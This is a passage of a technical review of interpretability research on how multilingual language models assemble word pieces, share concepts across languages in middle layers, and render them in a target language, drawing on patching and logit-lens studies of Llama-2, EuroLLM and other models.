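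The nearness of hidden states to English doesn't show that the model depends on English either. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) averaged the hidden states for each language and subtracted the directions in which the averages differed while the model ran. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the states for other languages moved towards the English cluster, and the model increasingly answered in English, whatever the language of the prompt. For their main tests, they removed the directions in the middle layers and restored them in higher layers. The average score on maths problems in 11 languages rose by between 0.5 and 3.5 points in all ten models, and no model lost more than 0.4 points on the English problems.

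Subtracting the parts of the states that distinguish one language from another moved the states closer to English, and the models did slightly better at maths. But the English states barely moved, so the supposedly shared remainder may itself be largely English. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) raises a similar problem. Switching off the neurons identified as English had a negligible effect on English performance, unlike the same test in other languages. The paper attributes this to almost all languages sharing the neurons English uses, which leads the method to class them as general.

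The model could also depend on English in ways the other two measurements would miss. An English-specific component might help it recall a fact at an early position and write the result along the context axis, where the lens wouldn't detect it. If the contribution were small, the state as a whole could still resemble Chinese text. The model could then answer in faultless Chinese that shows no English habits.

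English habits in a model's answers are also separate from a lean towards English in its middle layers. In the worked example, the final scores are 0 and 20, and the answer contains no trace of the English phase. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) found that a consistent latent language was not always necessary for the best results on translation and on questions about geography and culture, because the models adapted to the target language near their final layers. Conversely, a model could learn English habits from French text badly translated from English, without any lean towards English in its middle layers.

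Researchers can measure these habits without examining the model's internals. For *I play of the cello*, Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,583 pairs of sentences in seven languages, with the two sentences in each pair differing in construction. French speakers, for example, say "Je joue du violoncelle", literally "I play of the cello", while "Je joue le violoncelle" copies the English pattern. The researchers compared the probabilities that 39 models gave the two sentences, adjusting for length and word frequency. Models often gave the copied pattern the higher score, though less often in English than in other languages. In a separate test in Japanese, they had more trouble rejecting patterns borrowed from English than from other languages, which suggests a specific influence from English and not just general weakness in Japanese.

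That test records which sentences a model assigns high probability to, but the sentences it writes may differ. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) instead examines written output in English, French and Chinese, and measures separately how natural the vocabulary and the grammar are. Further training on preferred examples made the output more natural.

Schut and colleagues write that making semantic decisions in English likely leads to biased behaviour. It may, but showing this requires testing the behaviour itself. *Double Trouble* (2026), a study of bilingual training, is more cautious. It treats the differences it found in internal representations as a reason to test generated text, not as evidence of what that text will contain.

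## The first layers: assembling word pieces into meanings

According to Wendler and colleagues, the early layers join word pieces into words and words into larger units, a process researchers call *detokenization*. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", a word its model received as "Libert" and "arian". There is less evidence for the joining of words into larger units, but the same paper cites work in which models' early layers built a single representation of the name "Beats Music".

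### Finding the assembled word

The hidden state at a word's first piece can't contain information about the later pieces, so an assembled word has to appear at the last piece or after it. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for it at the last piece. They gave Llama-2-7B English words that are split into several tokens, saved the hidden state at the last token, and inserted that vector into a new prompt asking the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

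The model also uses the meanings it assembles. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries into two pieces and asked the model for each country's capital. It answered correctly 88% of the time. They then cancelled the feed-forward outputs that matched the full name, which occurred in only about 5% of layers, and accuracy fell to 41%. When they cancelled the same number of outputs at random, accuracy was 74%.

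Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, applied the method to fourteen languages, mainly in the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They found that pieces often join step by step. For the name "Layla", which the model receives as "L", "ay" and "la", they could recover "Lay" at the second piece after the first layer, and "Layla" at the third piece by the fifth layer. They saw the same pattern in languages from English to Gujarati.

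### Why some languages need more assembly

A model has relatively few word pieces to assemble in English. According to *Separate Before You Compress* (2026), English text averages about 1.3 tokens per word, while Sinhala and languages with similar scripts often exceed 3. An OpenAI tokenizer splits one Sinhala word into ten pieces.

Mehta and colleagues compared translations of the same texts in 111 languages. Odia needed about ten times as many tokens as English, despite having a similar number of characters, and Hindi needed more than four times as many. A language's script predicted the number of tokens better than the amount of data available for the language did. When a tokenizer splits characters into bytes, the model may have to assemble the characters before it can assemble words.

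Putting fragmented words back together takes up layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* examines 12-layer models trained on five languages, with a tokenizer built from equal amounts of text in each. Arabic words still broke into small fragments, and the models used the layers up to layer 3 to reassemble them. When the tokenizer left words intact, the first layer sometimes already linked words with the same meaning across languages. The input stage therefore probably doesn't end at a single layer, even within one model.

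Llama-2 can assemble at least some Arabic words. Kaplan and colleagues took the assembled vectors for such words, adapted them with a small amount of training, and added them to the vocabulary as single tokens, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The model then predicted the next token in Arabic text with 53.2% accuracy, almost the same as the original 53.5%. When they averaged the vectors of the pieces instead, accuracy was only 21.1%, so assembly involves more than averaging. They left out every word the model failed to assemble, so the result doesn't show how often assembly succeeds in Arabic.

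### The two steps in Llama-2-7B

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-2-7B that assemble word pieces into words. To have a reference for a correctly assembled word, they took English words that the model has as single tokens and split them artificially, so that it could process "poor" both as one token and as "po" plus "or". They measured success by the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the hidden state at the last piece and that of the single token.

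The split "po|or" scored 0.91, while "err|or" scored 0.48. The model tended to behave more strangely on splits with low scores. After "advance|d", for example, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the final "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time in the highest-scoring fifth of splits, and 24% of the time in the lowest-scoring fifth.

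They then paired successful splits with failed ones in two ways:

- **Same last piece**, as in "po|or" and "err|or". At the last position the two runs start from the same embedding, so any difference has to arrive through attention.
- **Same first piece**, as in "fo|lder" and "fo|od". Attention has almost the same information to bring to the last position, so the difference has to come from how the model processes the last piece.

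In the first kind of pair, they copied one layer's attention output at the last position from the "po|or" run into the "err|or" run. If the later state then came to resemble "poor", the copied output had carried the contribution of "po". The effect was largest at Layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero), where copying the attention output closed 53% of the gap between the failed and successful runs.

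In the second kind of pair, the same swap closed 1% of the gap, while copying the output of Layer 1's feed-forward network closed 53%. This suggests that attention brings information about the first piece to the last position, and the feed-forward network then combines it with the piece already there.

Attention also carries information between separate words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention swap with word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". The swap closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Layer 1 attention therefore matters much more for joining pieces than for ordinary sequences of words.

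Kaplan and colleagues describe the second step as feed-forward networks retrieving words from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter disagree. They scaled the Layer 1 feed-forward output up and down, found that the success score changed smoothly, and concluded that the network doesn't look up discrete entries. That conclusion seems too strong, because scaling a vector would probably change the score smoothly even if the vector came from a lookup.

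### Longer words and other models

In Llama-2-7B, the hidden state at the last piece of a two-piece word carried enough information by Layer 2 to close 80% of the gap. Six-piece words reached that point by Layer 6. A third piece added about three layers, but each further piece added less than one, partly because the middle pieces pass information along in parallel.

These layers are earlier than the ones Kaplan and colleagues found, probably because the two tests have different requirements. In the patching test, later layers can finish assembling the word's meaning after the swap, while the repetition test requires a vector that can already stand in for a word at the model's input.

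Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. The number of layers these steps took depended on how the model encodes token order. With *learned absolute* encoding, the model adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding of the token there. *Rotary* encoding, which Llama-2 uses, rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that the comparison depends directly on the distance between two tokens. Two-piece words took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 in models with learned absolute encoding. Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary encoding makes it easier for attention to pick out the previous token, but they haven't tested this.

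Here is the first layer at which the state closed 80% of the gap in some of these models:

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | 2 pieces | 3 pieces | 4 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-1B | rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

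ALiBi lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows. BLOOM stands out because it is multilingual and needed more than half its layers to assemble four-piece words. If the same held for languages whose words its tokenizer splits into many pieces, word assembly could overlap with the layers where the account places concepts.

Busigin and Pinter also tested whether they could predict from an early hidden state if assembly would succeed. They counted the fifth of splits with the highest scores as successes and the fifth with the lowest as failures, and found the direction that runs from the average failed state to the average successful one. They then rated new splits by how far their states lay along that direction. They report the result as an *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success rates higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation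 gives 1. At Layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the AUROC was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. Leaving out the middle 60% of splits made the task easier.

All of these tests used English words that exist as single tokens. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their method can't cover words that are always split, and assembly matters most for those words.

### Why the logit lens shows nothing until halfway

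If Llama-2-7B assembles most words within about seven layers, it is odd that the logit lens shows no sign of the answer until around layer 16. Slow assembly is unlikely to explain the delay, because Pythia-6.9B has twice as many layers as Pythia-1B but assembles words at the same layers. The English phase in Llama-2, however, starts about halfway through the network in every model size, and therefore at a later layer in deeper models.

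A better explanation is that Wendler and colleagues measured their phases only at the last token, which in the "fleur" prompt is a quotation mark. A quotation mark has no pieces to join, so its hidden state isn't assembling "fleur" in the first half of the layers. The model can assemble the word and form the concept at the position of "fleur" well before that information reaches the last token, where the lens could show it. This fits *Language Defaults Before Content*, where patching the last position began to transfer content only about halfway through the layers.

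Moving the lens to "fleur" might not solve the problem, because the next token to predict there is a closing quotation mark. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this by comparing hidden states with the model's *input* embeddings. They split single-token English words into pieces and checked whether the hidden state at the last piece was closest to the embedding of the intact word. In Llama-2-7B, matches became frequent from layer 8, peaked at more than 80% around layer 15, and then declined, possibly because the hidden state was beginning to encode the next token instead. The model can therefore represent a word at that word's own position without predicting it as the next token.

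Even at the position where the model makes its prediction, useful information can build up before the lens shows it. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Removing the first layer was catastrophic, but the middle layers tolerated both changes well. From these and other experiments, they proposed four stages:

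1. **Detokenization** combines nearby tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest in the early layers, which fits this.
2. **Feature engineering** builds up information about the text, such as facts about the things it mentions.
3. **Prediction ensembling** begins about halfway through and turns that information into candidate next tokens.
4. **Residual sharpening** removes information that the prediction no longer needs.

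During the second stage, the logit lens showed very little progress towards the final prediction. Lad and colleagues write that features at this stage are "produced, rather than consumed". They tested on the Pile, a mostly English collection of text, so a long stretch with little visible progress also occurs outside translation. They warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that different kinds of tokens may follow different paths.

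The input space that Wendler and colleagues describe seems to cover Lad's first two stages. Their description of early word assembly is well supported, at least for English, but the 40 layers they assign to this phase in the 70B model measure how long it takes before the last position yields a prediction, rather than how long word assembly takes. At layer 20, the model could already have a fully formed concept at the position of "fleur" while the quotation mark at the last position still yields no prediction.

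The evidence on word assembly doesn't show that this concept is independent of language. Busigin and Pinter compared English words with themselves, so their test would give the same result whether the assembled state represented the English word "poor" or a meaning shared with the French "pauvre". To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to copy the state at the source word into a prompt with a different language and check whether the model's output still reflected the meaning.

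## The middle layers: whether concepts are independent of language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran this kind of test on Llama-2-7B. They copied hidden states between translation prompts in different languages and found that the meaning carried over. Others have since found the same in newer models. This is good evidence that languages share concepts in the middle layers, but it doesn't show that those concepts are neutral between languages.

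### Copying a state from one translation into another

Dumas and colleagues began at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. They paired a German-to-Italian translation prompt with a French-to-Chinese one and gave each a different word to translate. For example, the German word might mean "book", with "libro" as the right answer, and the French word "lemon", with 柠檬 as the right answer. They copied the last token's hidden state from the German–Italian run into the French–Chinese run at the same layer, then measured the probabilities of the Italian and Chinese words for both "book" and "lemon". They repeated this at each layer, from 0 to 31, for 200 pairs of prompts.

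The scoring was a little more lenient than in the original Llama-2 experiments. Any translation listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, counted as correct, so the French for "shop" could be "magasin", "boutique" or "commerce".

| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer | What the copied state changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | the language |
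| from about 16 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | the language and the concept |

In the middle row, the state copied at layers 12 to 16 evidently specified Italian but not yet "book", so the later layers still took "lemon" from the French word and expressed it in Italian. From about layer 16, the copied state also contained the concept "book".

The account of the input space predicts the result in the top row. To find out what the last token's state holds before layer 12, Dumas and colleagues replaced it with the state from a prompt that had the same layout but random words in random languages, which leaves the model no task to work out. Doing this at layers 0 to 11 did not harm the French–Chinese translation. When the source prompt had no solved examples, copying started to harm the answer at layer 4. When the source prompt had "@" signs instead of quotation marks, copying harmed the answer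 in the first few layers but very little at layers 5 to 11.

They suggest that by then the state marks where the answer goes, whatever symbol is there. The first half of the network therefore does some computation at the quotation mark in the "fleur" prompt, but none of it seems to involve the concept of a flower.

The Chinese word for "book" did not become the likely answer at any layer. By the time the concept reaches the last token, that token's state already contains the output language, so copying the whole state transfers both. The experiment could therefore change the language without changing the concept, but could not change the concept without changing the language.

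### Separate or entangled

Two hypotheses, which Dumas and colleagues call H1 and H2, fit these results. Under H1, the model represents concept and language independently. It works out the output language, identifies the concept, and then turns the concept into a word of that language. Under H2, every concept representation belongs to some language. The model forms something like "the German concept of a book" and then applies a procedure for translating German into Italian.

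For ten languages, H2 requires 90 translation procedures, one for each ordered pair of languages, whereas H1 requires only ten, one for each output language. This makes H1 more plausible before any testing, but a model with billions of parameters might have room for many procedures.

Both hypotheses predict that copying at the word itself should produce the missing answer, "book" in Chinese (书). So Dumas and colleagues copied the hidden states at the last token of the German word, from a chosen layer onwards, to the last token of the French word. The model then gave 书 a high probability, provided the copying started at layer 15 or earlier. If it started later, the prompt's last token had already received information from the French word.

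This shows that the assembled state at a word carries a meaning the model can express in another language. It doesn't distinguish between H1 and H2, because the swap amounts to typing a German word into a French prompt, which a model with a German-to-Chinese procedure could handle.

To tell the hypotheses apart, they averaged. For each concept they wrote five prompts, with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and with a different output language in each. They took the mean of the five states at the word and put it into the French–Chinese prompt. Under H1, each state is the sum of a concept part c and a language part l, so

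average = c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅) / 5

Averaging the five states keeps the concept part at full size, because it is the same in each, while the language parts partly cancel. If, for illustration, every part has length 1 and all of them are at right angles to each other, a single state has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. In the average, the language part shrinks to a length of 0.45, which raises the cosine to 0.91.

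Under H2, the five states have no common part. If they are at right angles, their average has a cosine of only 0.45 with each. A procedure for translating German would then receive a weak German state mixed with four others. Dumas and colleagues expected this interference to lower the probability of the right answer.

The average worked better than the state from German alone. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts that differed only in their solved examples brought no improvement, so the benefit came from mixing languages and not simply from averaging out the quirks of individual prompts. The paper compares this to a majority vote, in which the other languages compensate when one represents a word poorly.

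If the average had merely worked, H2 could have explained it, since a faint German state might be enough when nothing in the mixture points to a different concept. An improvement is harder for H2 to explain, but it could have come from copying. Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the Chinese word itself. A later study of EuroLLM removed this confound.

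Dumas and colleagues also had the model generate definitions instead of single words. They gave it a prompt with dictionary definitions, such as "apple" followed by a description of a fruit with red, yellow or green skin, and replaced the state at the final word with an averaged concept. They then used a separate language model to measure how similar the generated definitions were to reference definitions. Definitions generated from averaged concepts were about as good as, or better than, those the model wrote when prompted normally, and slightly better than those from a single language. It made little difference whether the averaged states came from translation prompts or definition prompts, so the shared state is unlikely to be a peculiarity of the translation format.

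Averaging also helped in Llama-2-70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, and the definition results extended to Aya and Gemma 2 2B. The gap between when the language appears and when the concept appears was less consistent. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, the layers that changed only the language had a weaker effect than in Llama-2-7B, which suggests that these models compute language and concept closer to the same time.

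### Shared concepts during training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, applied the averaging test to 26 copies of EuroLLM-1.7B saved at successive points in its training. The model belongs to a family trained mainly on European languages. English made up half of its training text for the first 90% of training and about a third after that.

They changed the method in several ways. They never averaged states from English or from either language of the prompt that received the average. For French-to-English translation, for example, they averaged over 42 pairs of other languages. This exclusion removes the loophole with Chinese. They took 256 pairs of concepts, covering 398 distinct concepts, from a set of human translations. They also checked the whole word that the model wrote, not just its first token, because different words such as "organ" and "organizer"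 may begin with the same token.

Putting in the averaged concept gave about the same accuracy as ordinary translation, or better, at most points in training and for most language pairs. The first saved version of the model comes from around 48 billion tokens into training, a little over 1% of the total. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts emerge early. But the earliest versions often copied words instead of translating them, so their ordinary translation accuracy was easy to match.

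A further control supports the idea that mixing languages helps. When the inserted state came from a prompt in the same two languages as the receiving prompt, accuracy was no better than in ordinary translation and often worse, particularly for languages with little training data. Patching itself evidently lowers accuracy, but in many cases averaging over other languages more than made up for the loss.

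Languages differed in how well they connected to the shared concepts. The gains were largest when the answer had to be in English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. The input language mattered much less than usual, as expected if the patch replaces most of the processing of the input word. It still mattered somewhat, with results fluctuating most when the input language was Swahili, which wasn't in the training data.

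The results also depended on word frequency. With English as the output language, the model translated the most common words correctly early on, but it almost never got some rare words right from an averaged concept. For the rarest words from French and Spanish, ordinary translation did better than the patch. So the claim that the languages share concepts is weaker for rare words than for common ones.

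They repeated the test on two larger models, with English as the output language. Apertus 8B, whose training data covers more than 1,800 languages, already passed at its earliest available checkpoint. That checkpoint was saved after 210 billion tokens of training, so it gives little evidence of when sharing began. OLMo-2 7B, trained on an English corpus that accidentally included some other languages, also showed shared concepts. These took longer to develop, and the patch succeeded less often than in EuroLLM and Apertus.

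### What the improvement consists of

Körner and colleagues had native speakers examine the answers in English, Chinese and Russian, and found that some of the gain from averaging had causes other than the model translating better from a purified concept.

One is ambiguity, as with the French "avocat", which means both "lawyer" and "avocado". In ordinary translation the model wrote "avocado" where the dataset's answer was "attorney", but with the averaged concept it wrote "attorney". Most other languages have unrelated words for the two meanings, so an average over them contains only one meaning. The translation of the Spanish "mañana" likewise changed from "morning" to "tomorrow".

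The other cause is copying. Given the French "tour", the model repeated "tour", which is also an English word, instead of giving the expected answer, "tower". The averaged concept contained no French spelling to copy, so the model translated. In both cases the patch gave the model information about which meaning the experimenters wanted, rather than improving its ability to translate.

I don't think this weakens the case for shared concepts, since an average can only resolve the ambiguity of "avocat" if the states for "lawyer" in several languages have something in common. But the size of the gain depends partly on how ambiguous the test words are, so a list of unambiguous words might show a smaller gain in a model that shares concepts just as fully.

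More of the wrong answers were partly right than entirely wrong. The partly right ones included more general words, related objects and wrong grammatical forms. An averaged state could therefore convey the rough meaning even when the model failed to produce the exact word. Exact matches became more common in the last tenth of training, when the developers added texts translated between many languages instead of mainly to and from English.

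### Whether the language or the concept comes first

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, did similar swaps with factual statements and seemed to find the opposite order from Dumas and colleagues. Each prompt was an unfinished sentence, such as "France's capital is", that gave a subject (France) and a relation ("capital of") and left the model to supply the answer. They copied the last token's state from an English prompt into a prompt in another language. They used XGLM and EuroLLM, two multilingual models that generate text from left to right, like Llama-2.

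In one setting, the English prompt was "France's capital is" and the Spanish prompt was "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). When a middle-layer state from the English prompt was inserted into the Spanish one, the model often answered "París", with the Spanish accent. The state had carried over the relation "capital of", but not the instruction to answer in English.

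Another setting kept the relation the same and varied the subject. States from somewhat later layers made the model answer in English about the subject of the other prompt, as if it completed "La capital del Reino Unido es" with "London" instead of "Londres". By that layer, the state specified the relation and the language but not yet the answer, which was added last.

In these models, the relation therefore came first, then the language, then the answer. Fierro and colleagues contrast this with the translation result, in which the language came first. But in a translation prompt, "put this into Italian" is the whole task, so the task and the language can hardly arrive separately. The concept in translation corresponds to the answer in fact recall, since both are what the model has to express. Compared this way, the two results agree, because in both the language is in place before the content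 of the answer.

Other work on translation fits this reading. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that syntax comes first in mGPT, then language, then concept, for example when the output changes between Vietnamese, which puts the noun before the adjective, and German, which puts the adjective first. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, too, the switch to English came a layer or two before the content.

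An early choice of language can be consistent with the account, which places the move into the target language in the last layers. The vertical axis in the sphere sketch allows the state to encode the output language early and the last layers to use that information.

This order didn't hold in mT5, the third model that Fierro and colleagues studied. It reads the whole prompt with a separate encoder before it starts to write, and the relation and the language reached its last token at about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest that a left-to-right model learns to pick up each piece of information when it becomes clearest, and that mT5 has the finished encoding from the start, so picking up information later has no benefit.

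### The heads that carry a concept

If concept and language are separate, it should be possible to move the concept alone into the last token, which the single-layer swap never did. Feucht, Todd and colleagues did this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) by copying only part of what reaches that token. Each layer's attention step has several *heads* that work in parallel. Each head learns which earlier positions to read and what information to copy from them. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads in total.

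Feucht and colleagues searched for heads that copy whole words, such as "waxwing", which the model receives as "w", "ax" and "wing". They copied the output of one head at a time at the position just before a repeated word begins, and checked whether this raised the probability of the word's *second* piece. A head that copies only the next token should have little effect on the second piece. They call the heads that passed this test concept induction heads. These heads tended to read the last piece of a word, where the studies of word assembly found the assembled meaning.

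Other heads copy text one token at a time. Disabling these token heads ruined the model's ability to repeat nonsense. The model could still translate, but it began to paraphrase sentences it was asked to repeat. Disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. The model could copy ordinary English words with either set of heads disabled, since either set can copy them.

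The two routes may help explain why, in the Llama-2 experiments, English words appeared in the middle layers even when the task was to copy a German word. If the concept heads run alongside the token-copying heads, the meaning of the German word reaches the last token whether or not the task requires it, and the lens could show that meaning as an English word. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't explain why the results for Estonian were different.

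To test whether concepts are independent of language, Feucht and colleagues saved the outputs of the top concept heads on a Spanish-to-Italian prompt and put them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. If the Spanish word meant "child", the model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with about 80 heads. A different set of heads changed the output language but not the concept.

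This separates concept from language more cleanly than a swap at the word itself, because it takes place at the last token, after other heads have already handled the language. The concept heads' output works for Chinese even though it came from a Spanish word in an Italian task.

### Shared concepts can still lean towards English

A concept representation is *shared* if the model can use the same one regardless of the languages of the input word and the answer. It is *neutral* if it is shared and no closer to one language than to the others. The patching experiments give strong evidence for sharing but very little for neutrality, and the averaging test shows why.

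The states in the earlier example have a concept part and a language part. If they also had a third part, of length 0.5, that pointed towards English whatever language the word came from, averaging five states would still shrink the language parts. The English part would keep its length because it is the same in every state. The average would therefore point more towards English than each state did, with a cosine of 0.42 instead of 0.33. The averaged concept would still work in every language, and the experiment would give the same result that Dumas and colleagues reported.

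The same holds for distances. If the states for "book" in five other languages were spread evenly around a circle with the English state at the centre, their average would be the English state, even though no English text went into it. A patched state could then do well because the model handles English best. Leaving English out of the average, as both groups did, can't rule this out.

As a control, Körner and colleagues compared the average over the other languages with the concept taken from an English-to-English prompt, in which the model only has to copy the word. If the average works only because it resembles the English state, the English state itself should work at least as well.

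EuroLLM's English state did better than the average for answers in English, especially early in training. For answers in Chinese and Russian, it was no better than the average and sometimes worse. EuroLLM's shared concepts therefore don't seem to be simply English concepts. In OLMo-2, the English state generally beat the average, most clearly at the start of training. But the OLMo-2 tests used only English as the output language, and the English state had also done better in EuroLLM for English answers.

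Even in EuroLLM, English had another kind of advantage, since no patched state did better in Chinese or Russian than ordinary translation from English. That could mean that the shared concepts lie closer to English, or only that the model has seen more translations from English than from any other language. Either could also explain Schut and colleagues' finding that English steering vectors work best.

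The fact-recall experiments can't show whether concepts are independent of language, since the copied states always came from English. For some languages, an English state from the middle layers raised the probability of the right answer above its normal level. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-3B and found that in the 21.3% of cases where the model answered correctly in the language of the question, the English answer began to rise first, from around layer 10. It concludes that the model retrieves facts in an "English-centric" concept space. A relation can transfer between languages even if the answer first decodes as English, because the concepts could be shared and still lean towards English.

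Feucht and colleagues call the output of the concept heads language-agnostic, but they also say in an ethics statement that these representations are "likely biased towards English". They mean that the representations may reflect the outlook of people in English-speaking regions, which is a claim about content, not distance. Their experiments did not measure either kind of bias.

### Removing the language part

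Zhao and colleagues test whether removing the language part leaves the model's reasoning intact, as it should if concept and language are separate.

Their subtraction works on the language directions, those along which the average hidden states of the 11 languages differ:

h′ = h − λ × (the part of h along the language directions)

The number λ sets how much of the language part to remove. Removing it improved reasoning slightly, as described earlier. Reversing the subtraction to amplify the language part lowered maths scores, most steeply in the model QwQ-32B. Removing the language part in the top layers often made the models switch away from the prompt's language when reasoning and answering. This is consistent with the account, in which only the last layers need the target language to produce words.

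The gains deserve some caution. The smallest was no larger than the difference between two scores for the same unmodified model, Qwen-2.5-3B, which got 56.4 in one comparison and 55.8 in another. The gains were often larger on a test of common sense, where Qwen-2.5-7B went from 68.1% to 74.0%, but its score in English also rose by five points. If English benefits nearly as much as the other languages, the improvement can't come mainly from bringing those languages into a common space.

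The subtraction also removes very little, because averages for 11 languages can differ along at most ten directions and a hidden state has thousands. It would remove a constant "this is Thai" signal, but most of a difference between how Thai and English represent one particular concept would remain. The result is evidence that the signal for the language of the text can be separated out, but it doesn't show that everything left over is the same in every language.

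After the subtraction, even the Chinese states moved towards English. Qwen's developers trained it mainly on Chinese and English, so one might have expected the Chinese states to stay where they were or form a second centre. It is as if English were the default when nothing marks a text's language.

*Separating Syntax from Language* reaches a similar idea by patching individual attention heads in Aya-Expanse and Llama. Swaps that involved English shifted the output less than English's differences in syntax would predict, and the paper speculates that English represents meaning "in a more neutral way". If so, "neutral" and "English" may describe the same region in these models, and for ordinary words there would be no clear answer to whether the concepts are neutral or English.

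### Words that English lacks

These experiments use ordinary words almost entirely. Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from 200 picturable words in Basic English, a simplified English vocabulary. Feucht and colleagues used the same translation data for their test of language, and Körner and colleagues used a broader set but kept only nouns. *Translation Heads* (2026) patches whole sentences, but its 20 main translation directions are all to or from English.

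A list of common English words is a weak test of whether concepts are neutral between languages. Most languages have words for a book and a lemon with nearly the same meanings, so a model would give the same answers whether its concept of a lemon was neutral or English. The answers would differ only for concepts that languages divide up differently.

Dumas and colleagues mention but didn't study "Waldeinsamkeit", German for the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. When a language has no word for a concept, linguists call this a lexical gap, and such gaps are common. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026), a study of words for relatives, cites a database with 198 concepts and 37,370 gaps across 699 languages. It also cites work showing that resources built around English merge such concepts into broader ones, losing distinctions of age, gender or line of descent.

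Models appear to represent words that lack a single-word translation differently from words that have one. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) could distinguish the two groups using only the vectors that multilingual models assign to them. This suggests that a word like "Waldeinsamkeit" has no close match in the other language's part of the space, but it doesn't show how the model handles the word when translating.

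The averaging test doesn't work for "Waldeinsamkeit" because the word has no equivalents in other languages to average. The definition test could work, since one could insert the hidden state for the German word into a French definition prompt and check whether the resulting definition mentions both the woods and the solitude.

Words for relatives would allow a sharper test, since several other languages share distinctions that English words don't make. Chinese, Japanese and Hungarian have separate everyday words for an older brother and a younger one (哥哥 and 弟弟 in Chinese), while English has only "brother". An experimenter could average the states for "older brother" from Chinese and Japanese and insert the result into a prompt that asks for Hungarian. If the model reliably produced "báty" (older brother) rather than "öcs" (younger brother), the shared concept would contain a distinction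 that no single English word makes. If it produced either word at random, but still translated correctly when working directly from Chinese, that would suggest the averaged concept had kept only what "brother" expresses.

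## The last layers: putting a concept into a particular language

A concept that several languages share doesn't determine a word in any of them. By the end of the middle layers, the hidden state at the last token of the "fleur" prompt contains the concept of a flower and the information that the answer should be in Chinese, which appeared slightly earlier. The last layers have to combine the two to produce 花.

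### Combining a concept with a language

The simplest way to combine them would be addition. In this invented example, the concept raises the scores of all words for "flower", English most of all, and the language signal raises the scores of all Chinese words:

| Token | Score from the concept | Score from the language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 花 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| flower | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 雪 ("snow") | 0 | 6 | 6 |
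| fleur | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With only the concept, the model would output "flower". The language signal by itself doesn't distinguish 花 from 雪, but combined with the concept, it gives 花 about 98% of the probability.

Wendler and colleagues also expect the last layers to drop information that is irrelevant to predicting the next token, which would explain the rise in token energy near the end of Llama-2.

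In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) found a related change in Llama-2-7B. They asked the model factual questions in 12 languages and used the logit lens to rank the right answer at each layer, both in the language of the question and in English. Both versions rose in the ranking from about layer 12. From layer 28 of 32, the English version fell while the other kept rising. Around the same layer, the hidden states for the same question in English and in another language became less similar.

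A fall in the English word's rank is more informative than a fall in its probability, because its probability must fall when another word takes most of the probability, while its rank falls only if other tokens overtake it. But a strong signal for Chinese could lift many Chinese words past the English one without removing anything from the state. The result therefore shows that the state stops favouring English words, but not that the last layers discard information.

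If they do discard it, the model loses little, because when it processes the next token, attention in the middle layers reads the middle-layer states of earlier positions, where the full concept is still available.

### Separate heads for the concept and the language

The closest test of this step used a model that also reads images. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, whose language part has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each. They showed it coloured shapes and asked "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French or Chinese. The model always named the right shape in the language of the question.

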